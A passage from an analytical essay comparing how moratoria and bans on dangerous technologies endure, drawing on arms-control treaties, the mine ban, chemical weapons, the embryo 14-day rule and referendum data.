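An end date pressures people to agree on a replacement only if they would be worse off without one. In Switzerland, expiry would formally have favoured the companies that wanted to sell genetically modified seed, but some of them preferred a short extension to a market without clear rules. Opponents of modified crops were content with repeated extensions, so the deadlines gave them little reason to accept permanent rules.

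Switzerland's moratorium has lasted four times as long as voters were promised, but it still has an end date, and its opponents have used the renewals to win concessions. It does not fit very well with the claim by Matthew Barnett, a critic of proposals to pause AI, that moratoria either end quickly or become bans.

In the nuclear case, unlike the others, no single authority could decide what came next. A national parliament can extend a moratorium for everyone under its laws, even after the deadline, as the Swiss parliament did in 2022. Eisenhower could extend only the American pledge, and he could not restore the moratorium once the Soviet Union had decided to test.

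## Do restraints without an end date hold better against political pressure?

A restraint with no end date cannot expire the way the US assault weapons ban did in 2004, so its opponents have to repeal it or, if it is a treaty, withdraw from it. But many treaties let members withdraw after giving notice, and governments have left treaties with no end date this way.

### The case for each form

An end date gives opponents a regular opportunity to bargain. In the example of the thirty states, eight could refuse to renew the restraint until the others offered something in return, then ask for more at the next renewal. Without an end date, they lose that opportunity, firms can invest in alternatives with more confidence, and governments have less reason to keep the forbidden capability in reserve. A government that expects a weapons ban to end in five years may keep its stockpiles and factories,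 which then make the ban easier to abandon.

A government may accept for ten years a restraint it would never accept forever, and it can ask for better terms when the ten years are up. An end date may also persuade an unhappy member to stay. Suppose a restraint does a government 2 units of harm a year, and leaving would do it 15 units of harm by damaging its relations with other members. If the government expects the restraint to last more than seven and a half years, it does better to leave. If the restraint ends in five years, staying does only 10 units of harm, so the government will wait.

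### How often treaties have end dates

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied 234 agreements from 1925 to 2004, chosen at random from those registered with the United Nations. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019) describes the sample, which covers economics, the environment, human rights and security. Most of the agreements have a finite term, including over 80% of the economic ones and just over half of the environmental ones, according to her book *The Continent of International Law* (2016). The typical agreement also has a withdrawal clause.

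Koremenos thinks governments choose finite terms when they cannot predict how the gains and losses from an agreement will change. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), she used a formal model to predict that finite terms would be more common when this uncertainty was high and governments disliked risk, and less common when such terms were costly. Her researchers judged that 60% of the agreements she studied faced high uncertainty of this kind. To avoid bias, a separate group recorded the agreements' duration provisions. The data supported her predictions.

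One of Koremenos's examples is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which set export quotas to keep prices up. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while many African producers expected to grow. A limited term let both sides sign. Governments negotiated new quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8%. She thinks the United States would probably have refused to join a permanent agreement, since it disliked cartels and wanted this one only to stop Latin American economies from collapsing during the Cold War.

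Time limits may also make an agreement easier to reach. According to *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014), negotiations took twice as long when an agreement had no end date. Negotiators have more reason to fight over terms that may bind them indefinitely.

These findings concern how governments design agreements, so they don't show which form would last longer under the same pressure. Uncertainty may also be only part of the explanation. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that existing laws and institutions also significantly influence the choice. Still, governments usually find it hard to predict what they would lose by giving up a new technology, so they will probably want either an end date or a way out.

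### What the nuclear powers gave for a permanent treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force in 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and all members promised to pursue negotiations on disarmament. The United States and the Soviet Union had wanted the treaty to last indefinitely, but Italy and some other countries were unwilling to give up nuclear weapons forever. The negotiators settled on 25 years, after which a majority of members would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

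In May 1995 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely, without a vote, as part of a package in which they also agreed to strengthen their five-yearly reviews and adopted disarmament goals. These included a treaty banning all nuclear tests by 1996, early negotiations to end the production of material for nuclear weapons, and systematic efforts to reduce nuclear arsenals. Arab governments objected to making the treaty permanent while Israel remained outside it. They obtained a resolution, sponsored by the United States, Britain and Russia, that called for a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

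The 1995 decision to extend the NPT indefinitely was permanent, while the other parts of the package depended on what governments did later. The United Nations adopted a test-ban treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force. Governments have not agreed on a treaty to end the production of weapons material, and the Middle East has no zone free of nuclear weapons. If the members had extended the NPT for only 25 years, the countries without nuclear weapons could have demanded progress in 2020 as a condition of renewal, but they would also have risked losing the treaty if the negotiations failed. The indefinite extension made the restraint more secure by removing the need for renewal, which also took away a means of pressing the nuclear powers to disarm.

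Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely in 1995, but a member can still withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

### New START runs out

New START limited the long-range nuclear weapons that the United States and Russia could deploy. It came into force in 2011 for ten years and allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021. The treaty was working badly by the time it expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had stopped allowing inspections and sharing data in 2023, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), although both countries said they were keeping to the limits. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an official report that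 Russia may have slightly exceeded the limit on deployed warheads during parts of 2024.

Neither government used its right to withdraw. Perhaps the approaching end date made it easier to wait, as in the example above, but the treaty also gave each government a reason to stay by limiting its rival.

In September 2025, President Putin offered to observe New START's main limits informally for another year. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that President Trump called this a "good idea", but his government never formally replied. American officials objected that New START did not cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons or any of China's. Trump wanted a better treaty, while China refused to take part in negotiations. Six days after New START expired, the Russian foreign minister said Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States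 did.

The limits had become a conditional moratorium that either government could end without notice. In August, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that no talks were under way (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association told the paper he had no information that the United States had exceeded the limits. Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They gave no time frame and made no arms-control commitments, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

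The expiry gave the United States a chance to ask for better terms, but Russia and China had no obligation to accept them. Coffee exporters had more reason to compromise at each renewal, because without an agreement they would all have faced lower prices.

A permanent treaty might not have lasted any longer than New START. In the 1987 INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up their intermediate-range missiles, with no end date. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer observe the treaty. The main difference is that the United States had to announce and give reasons for leaving the INF Treaty, whereas New START ended on a date that both governments had known for years.

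New START also offers only weak support for the idea that end dates encourage governments to keep capabilities in reserve. The United States had spare capacity when the treaty expired, and an American official pointed out that the president could order its use. But New START limited deployed weapons and did not require either country to destroy its stored warheads, so a permanent treaty with the same terms would have left the same reserves in place.

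### Five countries leave the mine ban

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 has no end date and does more than New START to remove the capability it forbids. Its members may not use, produce or transfer anti-personnel mines, and they must destroy their stockpiles. Any member may withdraw on six months' notice if it explains its reasons, and five European countries did so in 2025.

| Country | Gave notice (2025) | Left |
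|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | 27 June | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August | 20 February 2026 |

All five border Russia. In March 2025, the Polish and Baltic defence ministers said their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" to defend NATO's eastern flank (JURIST's *Poland, Baltic states recommend withdrawing from Ottawa Convention over security concerns* (2025)). Estonia said in its notice that Russia's war against Ukraine posed an existential threat to neighbouring states (the UN's *Estonia* (2025)). The government argued that mines could help slow an invasion if its forces used them alongside other weapons.

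Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) argues that the withdrawals needlessly put civilians at risk. Tamar Gabelnick, who directs the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, objected that such treaties exist to limit what governments do in war, so leaving when war looked possible showed "remarkably bad faith" (quoted in Mines Action Canada, 2025).

Under the Mine Ban Treaty, a member that is at war when its six months' notice runs out cannot leave until the war ends. This rule stopped Ukraine from leaving. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that Ukraine instead announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, but the other members replied that the treaty did not allow this. The rule binds governments when they are most tempted to use mines, but it also gives a government that expects an invasion a reason to leave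 early.

The treaty's unlimited duration did not stop these five countries from leaving, but it kept the ban in force for everyone else. The treaty had 166 members before they left, and Lebanon joined in May 2026. Destroying stockpiles had also made it slower and more expensive, though not impossible, to return to using mines. Abramson reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland planned to start producing them again.

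### Promises that governments will want to break

Gabelnick's objection is persuasive because the temptation was predictable. In 1997, anyone could have foreseen that a country would find mines more useful if an invasion seemed likely. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if its maker will later have reason to abandon it, even if nothing unexpected happens.

Suppose a government bans a cheap but hazardous refrigerant to encourage a firm to build a factory for a safer one. The factory costs 60 and earns a profit of 10 a year while the ban lasts. If the ban ends, the factory will only just cover its running costs. Once the factory exists, the government would gain 3 a year by allowing the cheap refrigerant again, because poorer customers would save money and others could still buy the safer product. The firm expects this, so it doesn't build the factory, and the government goes without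 the safer refrigerant because it couldn't credibly promise to keep the ban.

Announcing a permanent ban doesn't solve the problem if the government can repeal it the day after the factory opens. A ban that the government couldn't lift for ten years would be enough, because the factory pays for itself in six. Making repeal cost the government more than 3 a year would also work. The firm needs to know that the ban will be hard to repeal until it recovers its money. How hard the ban is to repeal depends on more than whether it has an end date.

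A treaty can make a promise harder to break. In a working paper, also called *The Continent of International Law* (2009), Koremenos cites a 1973 investment treaty between France and Mauritius. The government of Mauritius wanted to attract foreign investment by stopping future governments from seizing it. Koremenos's researchers found this kind of problem behind 18% of the 145 agreements they had examined by then, but behind only one of the 25 environmental agreements and none of the 25 security agreements. The sample is small, but it suggests that governments rarely use treaties in these two fields to bind their successors.

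Estonia could point to new evidence about Russia's intentions, so the Baltic withdrawals were not purely a case of time inconsistency. A rule that is hard to break will hold a government to its promise whether the government wants to leave because of a predictable temptation or because circumstances have really changed. Blocking only the first kind of exit requires someone with the authority to tell the two apart.

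### Restraints that cost little

Comparing how long permanent and temporary restraints have lasted can be misleading, because governments are more willing to make a restraint permanent when they give up little by observing it. Suppose there are 100 restraints, half of them easy to observe and half hard. An easy one has a 90% chance of lasting twenty years and a hard one a 40% chance, with or without an end date. If governments make 40 of the easy ones permanent but only 10 of the hard ones, about 80% of the permanent restraints will last twenty years, compared with about 50% of the temporary ones.

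| Form | Cheap restraints | Costly restraints | Expected to last twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No end date | 40 | 10 | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| End date | 10 | 40 | 25 of 50 (50%) |

The permanent restraints last much more often, although in this example leaving out the end date has no effect at all.

Koremenos gives an example of agreements without an end date demanding less of a country than temporary ones. The United States has ratified several human rights treaties that have no end date, including the convention against racial discrimination, but they required little change in its behaviour, while the temporary coffee agreements required it to police a cartel. She was criticizing a study by the legal scholar Julian Nyarko, which measured the durability of American agreements by how long they stayed on the official list of treaties in force. By that measure, an agreement that solved its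 problem and ended on schedule looks like a failure.

The Antarctic mining ban has required little sacrifice from its members so far. The landmine ban also began with members that were willing to give up the weapons, while the United States, Russia and China stayed out. When membership became a greater burden for Russia's neighbours, five of them left. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed, so the burden does not fully explain the withdrawals.

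The bias could also be in the opposite direction if campaigners fight hardest for permanence where they expect the most opposition. Permanent restraints would then face more pressure than temporary ones, and their record would make them look weaker than they are. The coffee and human rights agreements suggest that the first bias is more common, but nobody has measured either bias for restraints on dangerous technologies.

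### No end date, but a way out

If members can withdraw from a ban, leaving out the end date mainly affects the members that stay. If the mine ban had needed a unanimous vote to continue beyond 2025, any one of the five countries that withdrew could have ended it for all 166 members. Because the ban had no end date, each country could remove only itself, and it had to give six months' notice and defend its decision in public. The other members had time to object and did not have to renegotiate the ban when several governments wanted mines.

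This advantage is much smaller when there are only two parties, because one departure ends the restraint for both. It is also small when a single country could cause most of the harm. If any one of 30 states could release a dangerous organism, keeping the other 29 bound would give little protection against the one that left. A longer notice period may then be more useful than unlimited duration, since it gives the others time to change the departing government's mind or prepare defences.

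Governments could also leave out the withdrawal clause. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) explains that, under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a member can then leave only if all the others consent, unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. North Korea tried in 1997 to withdraw from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no withdrawal clause, and the UN still lists it as a member. North Korea remains legally bound by the covenant but does not respect its obligations.

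Governments are less willing to join a treaty they can't leave. Koremenos found that those that fear an uncertain future usually insist on being able to renegotiate or withdraw, so the states with the most to lose from a restraint may never sign one without an exit. The Madrid Protocol compromises with a restricted right to withdraw, which was enough to satisfy the United States but makes it harder to leave on impulse.

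## Is an absolute line stronger than a rule with conditions?

The Mine Ban Treaty forbids its members to use anti-personnel mines in any circumstances. In 1996, a year before the treaty, governments had agreed on a weaker rule that let armies lay long-lasting mines if they fenced, marked and guarded the area. Neither rule has an end date, but the treaty's ban is a bright line, a rule that allows no weighing of circumstances and makes breaches easy to see. Bright lines are usually easier to agree on and to police than rules with conditions. Some also become taboos, which people keep without calculating whether doing so benefits them, but people may then keep following a line after the facts have changed and it should be drawn elsewhere.

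### Why "none" can hold where "few" does not

The economist Thomas Schelling asked his students how they would meet a stranger in New York without arranging a time and place. As the American Economic Association recounts, many gave the same answer: under the clock at Grand Central Station at noon. Schelling called such an answer a focal point, and in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) he applied the idea to war. Two enemies that cannot negotiate may still hold back if each can guess where the other will stop. "No gas" is an obvious limit, whereas "some gas" leaves them to guess how much, where and against whom, and they may guess differently.

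An arbitrary number is hard to defend even when people can talk to each other. *Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'*, an essay on the book, points out that anyone who demanded 52.3% of a pie would have to explain why they had not asked for 51% or 55%. A limit of zero, like an equal share, does not need that kind of explanation.

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares two kinds of law on economic grounds. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule in advance, as with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. With a standard, such as a ban on "excessive" speed, a court settles the content after someone has acted. Rules take more work to write, but people can find out more easily what a rule requires, so they are more likely to comply. Kaplow therefore favours rules where many people face the same decision. A court that rules after a catastrophe is too late to prevent it, which is a reason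 to prefer a rule for some dangerous technologies even though they would give rise to very few decisions.

Kaplow also points out that a rule need not be simple. A ban with twenty precisely worded exceptions is still a rule, and it may fit the danger better than a ban with none. But exceptions make breaches harder to prove. Suppose a treaty bans a weapon, and a member hides one at each of five of its 50 military sites. Inspectors who visit ten sites at random have about a 69% chance of finding at least one, which is enough to prove a breach. If the treaty allowed ten weapons and the member had 15, each at a different site, the same inspectors could not prove a breach, because they would find at most ten. Tagging the ten permitted weapons would solve this, since any untagged weapon would then be illegal, but the members would have to agree on a tagging system and prevent cheating.

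An exception can also lead to wider use than its supporters wanted. Suppose a parliament has banned a pesticide, and some members want to allow it in greenhouses. The strictest members think nobody could police that exception. If the pesticide is to be used at all, they would rather have the same rules for every farm, so once the exception passes, they might vote to extend it to all farms.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
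|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | No use | Use anywhere | Greenhouses only |
| 30 | Use anywhere | Greenhouses only | No use |
| 35 | Greenhouses only | No use | Use anywhere |

A proposal to allow greenhouse use beats the ban by 65 votes to 35. A later proposal to allow the pesticide everywhere then beats greenhouse use, also by 65 to 35. Yet 70 members prefer the original ban to this outcome. They could vote to restore it, but by then the pesticide may have done irreversible harm. The moderates, who wanted only the greenhouse exception, get their last choice, so they should oppose the exception if they foresee the second vote.

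Eugene Volokh described this and several other routes in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003). For example, an exception may change people's attitudes or create an industry that lobbies for the next exception. A warning about a slippery slope is little more than a guess if nobody can say which route the slope would take.

### Is there a nuclear taboo?

In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Nina Tannenwald asks why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Korea, Vietnam or the 1991 Gulf War, when its opponents had none. Fear of retaliation is a weaker explanation in those wars than it would be in a war with the Soviet Union. She argues that public revulsion and anti-nuclear movements had helped create a moral prohibition. In 1953, President Eisenhower and his secretary of state privately agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the "tabu" on atomic weapons, but they failed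 to do so.

If the norm against using nuclear weapons is a taboo in the strict sense, people's views should not change much when breaking it becomes more useful. Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011) gives this stability as a key characteristic of taboos. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked Americans to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on a terrorist group's nuclear weapons laboratory. When both strikes had a 90% chance of success, about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear one. When the conventional strike's chance fell to 45%, about half did. *Atomic Aversion* concludes that the American public has only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons and mainly considers their military usefulness.

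*Where Is the Nuclear Taboo?* (2011), a Lawyers, Guns & Money blog post on the research, reports that most of those who still preferred conventional weapons said they worried about setting a dangerous precedent. That worry is a calculation about consequences, so it is evidence against a taboo. But it is also Schelling's reason for respecting a line, because nobody knows where other governments will stop once one has crossed it.

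In November 1945, 53.5% of Americans supported dropping both atomic bombs on Japan, and nearly another quarter wanted to go further, according to War on the Rocks. Support for the bombings later fell, but people might have changed their minds about a past war without changing what they would accept in a new one. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino tested this with an imaginary war that posed a choice like President Truman's. Three nationally representative groups read mock news reports in which the United States could either continue a ground invasion that might kill 20,000 of its soldiers or bomb an Iranian city to force a surrender, according to Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing*.

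About two-thirds preferred the bombing when it was conventional and would kill 100,000 civilians. Support fell to about 56% when the bomb was nuclear and would kill the same number, and to just under half when it would kill 2 million. Even then, 59% said they would approve if the president ordered the strike. Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that public support for protecting civilians was "shallow and easily overcome by the pressures of war". The gap between the first two groups shows that only about one person in nine was averse to nuclear weapons as such.

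Gelpi and Assaf (2020) objected that such tests use fictional scenarios without real political stakes, and ran their own experiment during the 2016 election campaign using Donald Trump's actual statements about nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, an article in *International Organization*, calls the survey evidence impressive but the theory behind it problematic. People may avoid nuclear weapons for several reasons, which lead to different predictions. A small, accurate nuclear weapon might not trouble someone who objects only to killing civilians, but it would still cross a line between nuclear weapons and all others.

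Later experiments have not supported the idea of a strong public taboo. In 1950, an American policy document predicted that foreigners would condemn a nuclear attack more than Americans would. Schwartz (2024) tested a version of this idea in the United States and India by varying which country carried out the attack. He reports in Lawfare that people supported nuclear use by an allied or partner country at least as much as by their own. Between 37% and 54% supported nuclear use by foreign countries, although none of the targets in his scenarios had nuclear weapons. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) draws on experiments since 2019 that used variations of the Iran scenario. It finds no general human attitude to nuclear weapons in war, because people's answers depend heavily on the context and their personalities.

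These experiments are good evidence that the public would not reliably stop a president who wanted to use nuclear weapons, but weaker evidence about whether a president would want to. A taboo works partly by keeping people from considering an option, and participants in the experiments were told to compare that option with the alternative. Officials may also differ from the public. Reid Pauly studied records of Cold War wargames and reported in 2018 that the American officials and experts who took part were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons. But they knew it was a game, and no experiment can reproduce a real crisis.

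### Gas, before and after Syria

Governments have broken the ban on chemical weapons several times, so its history shows how breaches affect a taboo. Richard Price's *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) traces the ban to an 1899 declaration at The Hague, in which governments renounced shells that spread asphyxiating gas before anyone had an effective one. Price argues that gas is not cruel enough, compared with other weapons, for its cruelty to explain the ban. People had come to see gas as a separate category, and this mattered a great deal.

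The declaration did not prevent the gas attacks of the First World War. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 again banned the use of chemical weapons, and the European powers did not use their large stocks against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War. Fear of retaliation may explain this restraint as well as a taboo does. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, Japan used it in China, and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s, all against opponents with little ability to retaliate in kind. Even so, in 1993 governments opened a stricter treaty for signature, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which also forbids states to possess the weapons.

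Syria was outside that treaty when its civil war began. In August 2012, President Obama said that moving or using "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons would cross a "red line", so his threat did not cover every use. In June 2013, his government concluded that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons on a small scale several times, and it responded by promising military support to the rebels. That August, a much larger sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed hundreds of people. Nobody can know whether a stricter threat would have prevented the attack, but a vague one gave the Syrian government a reason to test how much it could get away with.

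Obama then threatened air strikes, and under an agreement between the United States and Russia, Syria joined the convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. But the attacks continued. A sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people in 2017, and Syrian forces repeatedly dropped chlorine. The line was less clear for chlorine because the convention bans its use as a weapon, but inspectors could not require Syria to give it up, since cities need it to treat water.

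The taboo survived in the sense that Syria denied the attacks instead of claiming a right to carry them out, the United States and its allies bombed Syrian targets twice, and the members of the convention suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. But denying the attacks was easy, and none of this protected the people under attack. Gas may even have worked. In April 2018, rebels in the town of Douma agreed to leave within about a day of a chlorine attack. A taboo can outlast a breach if most governments still condemn the breach. That is somewhat reassuring when each breach does limited harm, but much less so when a technology could cause a catastrophe the first time someone used it.

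### Fourteen days

The limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory is a bright line but not a taboo, and Parliament can move it by passing an ordinary law. A British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed it in 1984. Nobody may grow a human embryo for more than 14 days or after the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first (Nuffield Council on Bioethics, *The 14-day rule for embryo research*, 2025). The primitive streak is a line of cells that marks where the body's main axis will form. Embryos rarely split into twins after it appears, so some people believe an individual begins at that point.

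Other stages of development could have served as the limit, and Warnock admitted that the choice was partly arbitrary. She wanted a number because "everyone can count up to 14", as quoted in BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 made the limit law. Even the regulator cannot license research beyond it, and breaking it is a crime. The Act treats the primitive streak as having appeared by the end of the 14th day, not counting any time the embryo spent frozen, so the limit doesn't depend on what someone sees under a microscope.

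*Bright-Line Policy and the Future of the Fourteen-Day Rule*, a 2025 commentary in the Hastings Center Report, credits the limit's success to its clarity, stability and public trust. *Science, ethics and the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (Devaney, 2025) calls its survival for over three decades remarkable. But for most of that time the limit, like the Antarctic mining ban, forbade something that nobody was yet in a position to do. When Parliament passed the Act, growing an embryo for longer than two weeks was "a purely imaginary notion", according to *Human embryo research*, a summary by the law firm Bristows.

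That changed in 2016, when two teams reported keeping embryos alive almost to the limit. BioEdge reported that the bioethicist John Harris called within days for an extension to 21 days. Scientists now destroy embryos at 14 days because the law requires it. The Progress Educational Trust, a charity that supports an extension, argues that the limit also discourages projects that would only come close to it. Researchers lose knowledge of the following weeks that might help to explain miscarriages and congenital disorders.

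In May 2021, the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many scientists follow, relaxed its own two-week limit. It set no new limit, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *International guidance limiting human embryo research to 14 days has been relaxed* (2021), but called for public discussion and left reviewers free to consider longer experiments case by case where the law allowed them. In Kaplow's terms, the society replaced a rule with a standard. The British limit stayed the same because the guidelines cannot override an Act of Parliament.

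British proposals to extend the 14-day limit on embryo research have kept a fixed number of days. *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?* (Appleby and Bredenoord, 2018) made the case for 28 days while describing the existing limit as a shining example of science policy. In 2024 the HFEA, the British fertility regulator, recommended extending the limit to 28 days, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. Most of the 70 participants in a 2023 public dialogue favoured extending or modifying the limit in some way, according to the organizers' press release, *Public support for extending the 14-day rule on human embryo research* (2023). The participants wanted any change to come with strong regulation, and 70 people are too few to represent the country.

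The 14-day limit was still in force in early December 2026, ten years after it began to matter. Its clarity may be part of the reason, but another part may be that Parliament has not had to vote to keep it. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent advisory body, had planned to publish a major review in autumn 2026, after a summit of more than 100 citizens.

On 10 November 2026, the Dutch Senate voted 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos for research. Previously, they could use only embryos left over from fertility treatment. One senator warned of a knock-on effect, according to Aleteia's *Les Pays-Bas autorisent la création d'embryons humains pour la recherche* (2026). It is too soon to judge that prediction, but the new law keeps the 14-day limit and the ban on implanting research embryos, as Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026)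 reports. Britain has allowed scientists to create research embryos since 1990 without extending its own 14-day limit, which suggests that relaxing one restriction does not always lead to relaxing the next.

New techniques can also bypass an absolute line. Scientists can now use stem cells to build models that resemble early embryos, and British law does not cover them. A limit counted in days makes little sense for a model that skips the first stages of development. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics opposes treating the models as embryos, partly because a similar legal interpretation has effectively stopped research on them in Australia. It prefers separate rules, including a ban on implanting the models in people or animals.

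### Moving a line without blurring it

Scheduling a review leads people to see a line as negotiable. Many people, for example, wrongly believe that the Antarctic mining ban expires in 2048. If Parliament announced that it would reconsider the embryo limit every five years, researchers could plan projects for the next extension, and campaigners on both sides would have to keep campaigning indefinitely.

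A taboo avoids this by making it shameful even to raise the question, but that also makes the question hard to raise when there is a good reason to. In 1925 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane argued that gas was more humane than high explosive because it killed a much smaller proportion of the soldiers it injured. He was right about the gases of the First World War, but his argument had little effect. This turned out to be fortunate, because German chemists discovered the first nerve agent in 1936. If governments had accepted gas because it seldom killed, they would have had to ban it again once armies wanted the deadlier kind. A taboo can protect people from dangers that nobody knows about yet, but it can also keep a harmless technology illegal, and it is hard for people who hold the taboo to tell which it is doing.

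The embryo limit offers a way to reduce this conflict by separating the people who must obey a line from those who may move it. However valuable an experiment might be, the regulator cannot grant a scientist a fifteenth day, but Parliament can still reconsider the 14-day limit. The law sets no date for doing so, and the reviews since 2016 began because laboratory techniques had improved. The arrangement therefore depends on someone noticing such changes and on legislators being willing to act.

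A further extension is also harder to justify when the reason for the first one does not apply beyond the new limit. Opponents of a 28-day limit can reasonably ask why it would not later become 42 days. Harris argued for 21 days because scientists could learn a great deal from another week, but that would probably be just as true of the week after. Supporters of 28 days have a better answer, since researchers can study later stages using tissue from terminated pregnancies and so have less need to grow embryos past 28 days.

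No legislature can change an international taboo, but governments can sometimes revise what a ban covers without reopening the ban. In 2019, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention added the Novichok nerve agents to the list of chemicals under its strictest controls, after one was used in an attack in Salisbury, England, the year before. They did not have to debate whether limited chemical warfare might be acceptable.

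## Why do prohibitions outlast their reasons, and how can one tell?

Reviews of the British limit on embryo research began once scientists could grow embryos for longer, but other prohibitions stay in force for decades while hardly anyone asks whether they are still needed. The United States has banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land since 1973 because of the noise, and the ban also covers flights that people on the ground would barely hear. An old ban may still be justified, however, so reviewers need some way to identify the outdated ones.

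### How a ban stays in place

Suppose 60 of a parliament's 100 members would vote to repeal a ban that has no end date, but each of them considers 40 other bills more urgent and the parliament passes 20 a year. The ban will survive even though most members oppose it.

If a ban also covers research, or makes it very expensive, the evidence that could justify repeal may never appear. Young scientists choose other fields, and funders support projects more likely to get permission. Officials can then truthfully say that nobody has shown the technology to be safe.

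Officials also have personal reasons for caution. Suppose lifting a ban on a medicine would save 50 patients a year and kill five. The families of the five will know what happened and may demand an inquiry. The families of the 50 who die under the ban will probably never learn that the medicine would have helped. An official who wants to avoid blame will keep the ban, and 45 more patients will die each year than if it were lifted.

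Some groups profit from a ban, such as firms that sell a substitute or the Swiss farmers who market their food as free of genetic modification. The ban also often weakens its opponents, since few companies can grow large enough to lobby for a product they are not allowed to sell.

Expertise also disappears during a ban, as engineers retire, universities close courses, and regulators lose the staff who could judge an application. This makes repeal riskier than it would have been earlier, even if the technology has not changed.

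A practical rule can become a moral one, as it did for many opponents of whaling. People who grow up with a ban may come to think the activity is wrong in itself, and then evidence that it is safe will not change their minds.

Such stories are easy to tell about any long-lasting ban but harder to confirm, since the ban may have lasted simply because most people wanted it.

### Eight hundred close votes

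The economist Zachary Freitas-Groff found a way to distinguish between the two explanations. He collected more than 800 policies from American state referendums since 1900 in which the result was within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. He then traced whether each policy was in force in later years.

Comparing measures that narrowly passed with measures that narrowly failed shows whether passing a measure itself makes it last. A measure that gets 50.5% of the vote is almost exactly as popular as one that gets 49.5%, and bad weather on polling day might have reversed either result. If laws followed public opinion alone, the two groups would be in force about equally often decades later, so any large gap between them must come from the vote itself. Comparing all the measures that passed with all those that failed would not have isolated this effect, because voters tend to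 pass popular measures, and a popular measure would probably last, or succeed at a later attempt, whatever happened in the first vote.

Economists call this method regression discontinuity. *Dynamic Regression Discontinuity* (2023) gives the example of a study that used close US House elections to measure how winning a seat affects a party's chances of winning it again.

Freitas-Groff found that 20 years after a close vote, policies that had narrowly passed were more likely to be in force than those that had narrowly failed, by more than 40 percentage points. The gap was still about that large after 100 years, when just under 80% of the narrowly approved policies were in force, compared with just under 40% of the narrowly rejected ones. So for every 100 policies that narrowly passed, about 40 are law a century later only because of how a few people voted. Many rejected measures did pass eventually,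 but mostly within the first few decades.

The 40-point figure partly reflects these later attempts. *Dynamic Regression Discontinuity* points out that voters may approve a measure the year after rejecting it, which makes the first vote seem less important than it was. Freitas-Groff adjusted for this and put the effect of a successful campaign at around 60%. The adjustment assumes that passing a measure has the same effect on the first attempt as on the fifth.

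His evidence fits inaction better than the other explanations. Public interest in a policy tends to peak around the vote and then fall, so few people try to change the result. Policies that affected more people directly, or that had more news coverage before the campaign, were less persistent. He found no sign that voters changed their minds because a policy had passed, or that policies built up their own support over time. These findings weaken profit and moral change as general explanations, though either may still matter for a particular ban. The study offers little evidence on lost research or expertise, which would not affect most of the subjects states put to a vote.

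Inaction also prevents new bans. About 60% of the narrowly rejected policies were still not in force a century later, and some of those may have been restraints that people needed.

These figures do not measure r, the chance that a government lifts a ban once the technology has proved safe, because many of the surviving policies presumably still had good reasons behind them. Freitas-Groff also found that the gap grew when he left out policies that had arguably become obsolete, because legislatures had often repealed those. That is mildly encouraging, although a plainly obsolete law is easier to repeal than a ban on a technology whose danger is still disputed.

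### A speed limit to control noise

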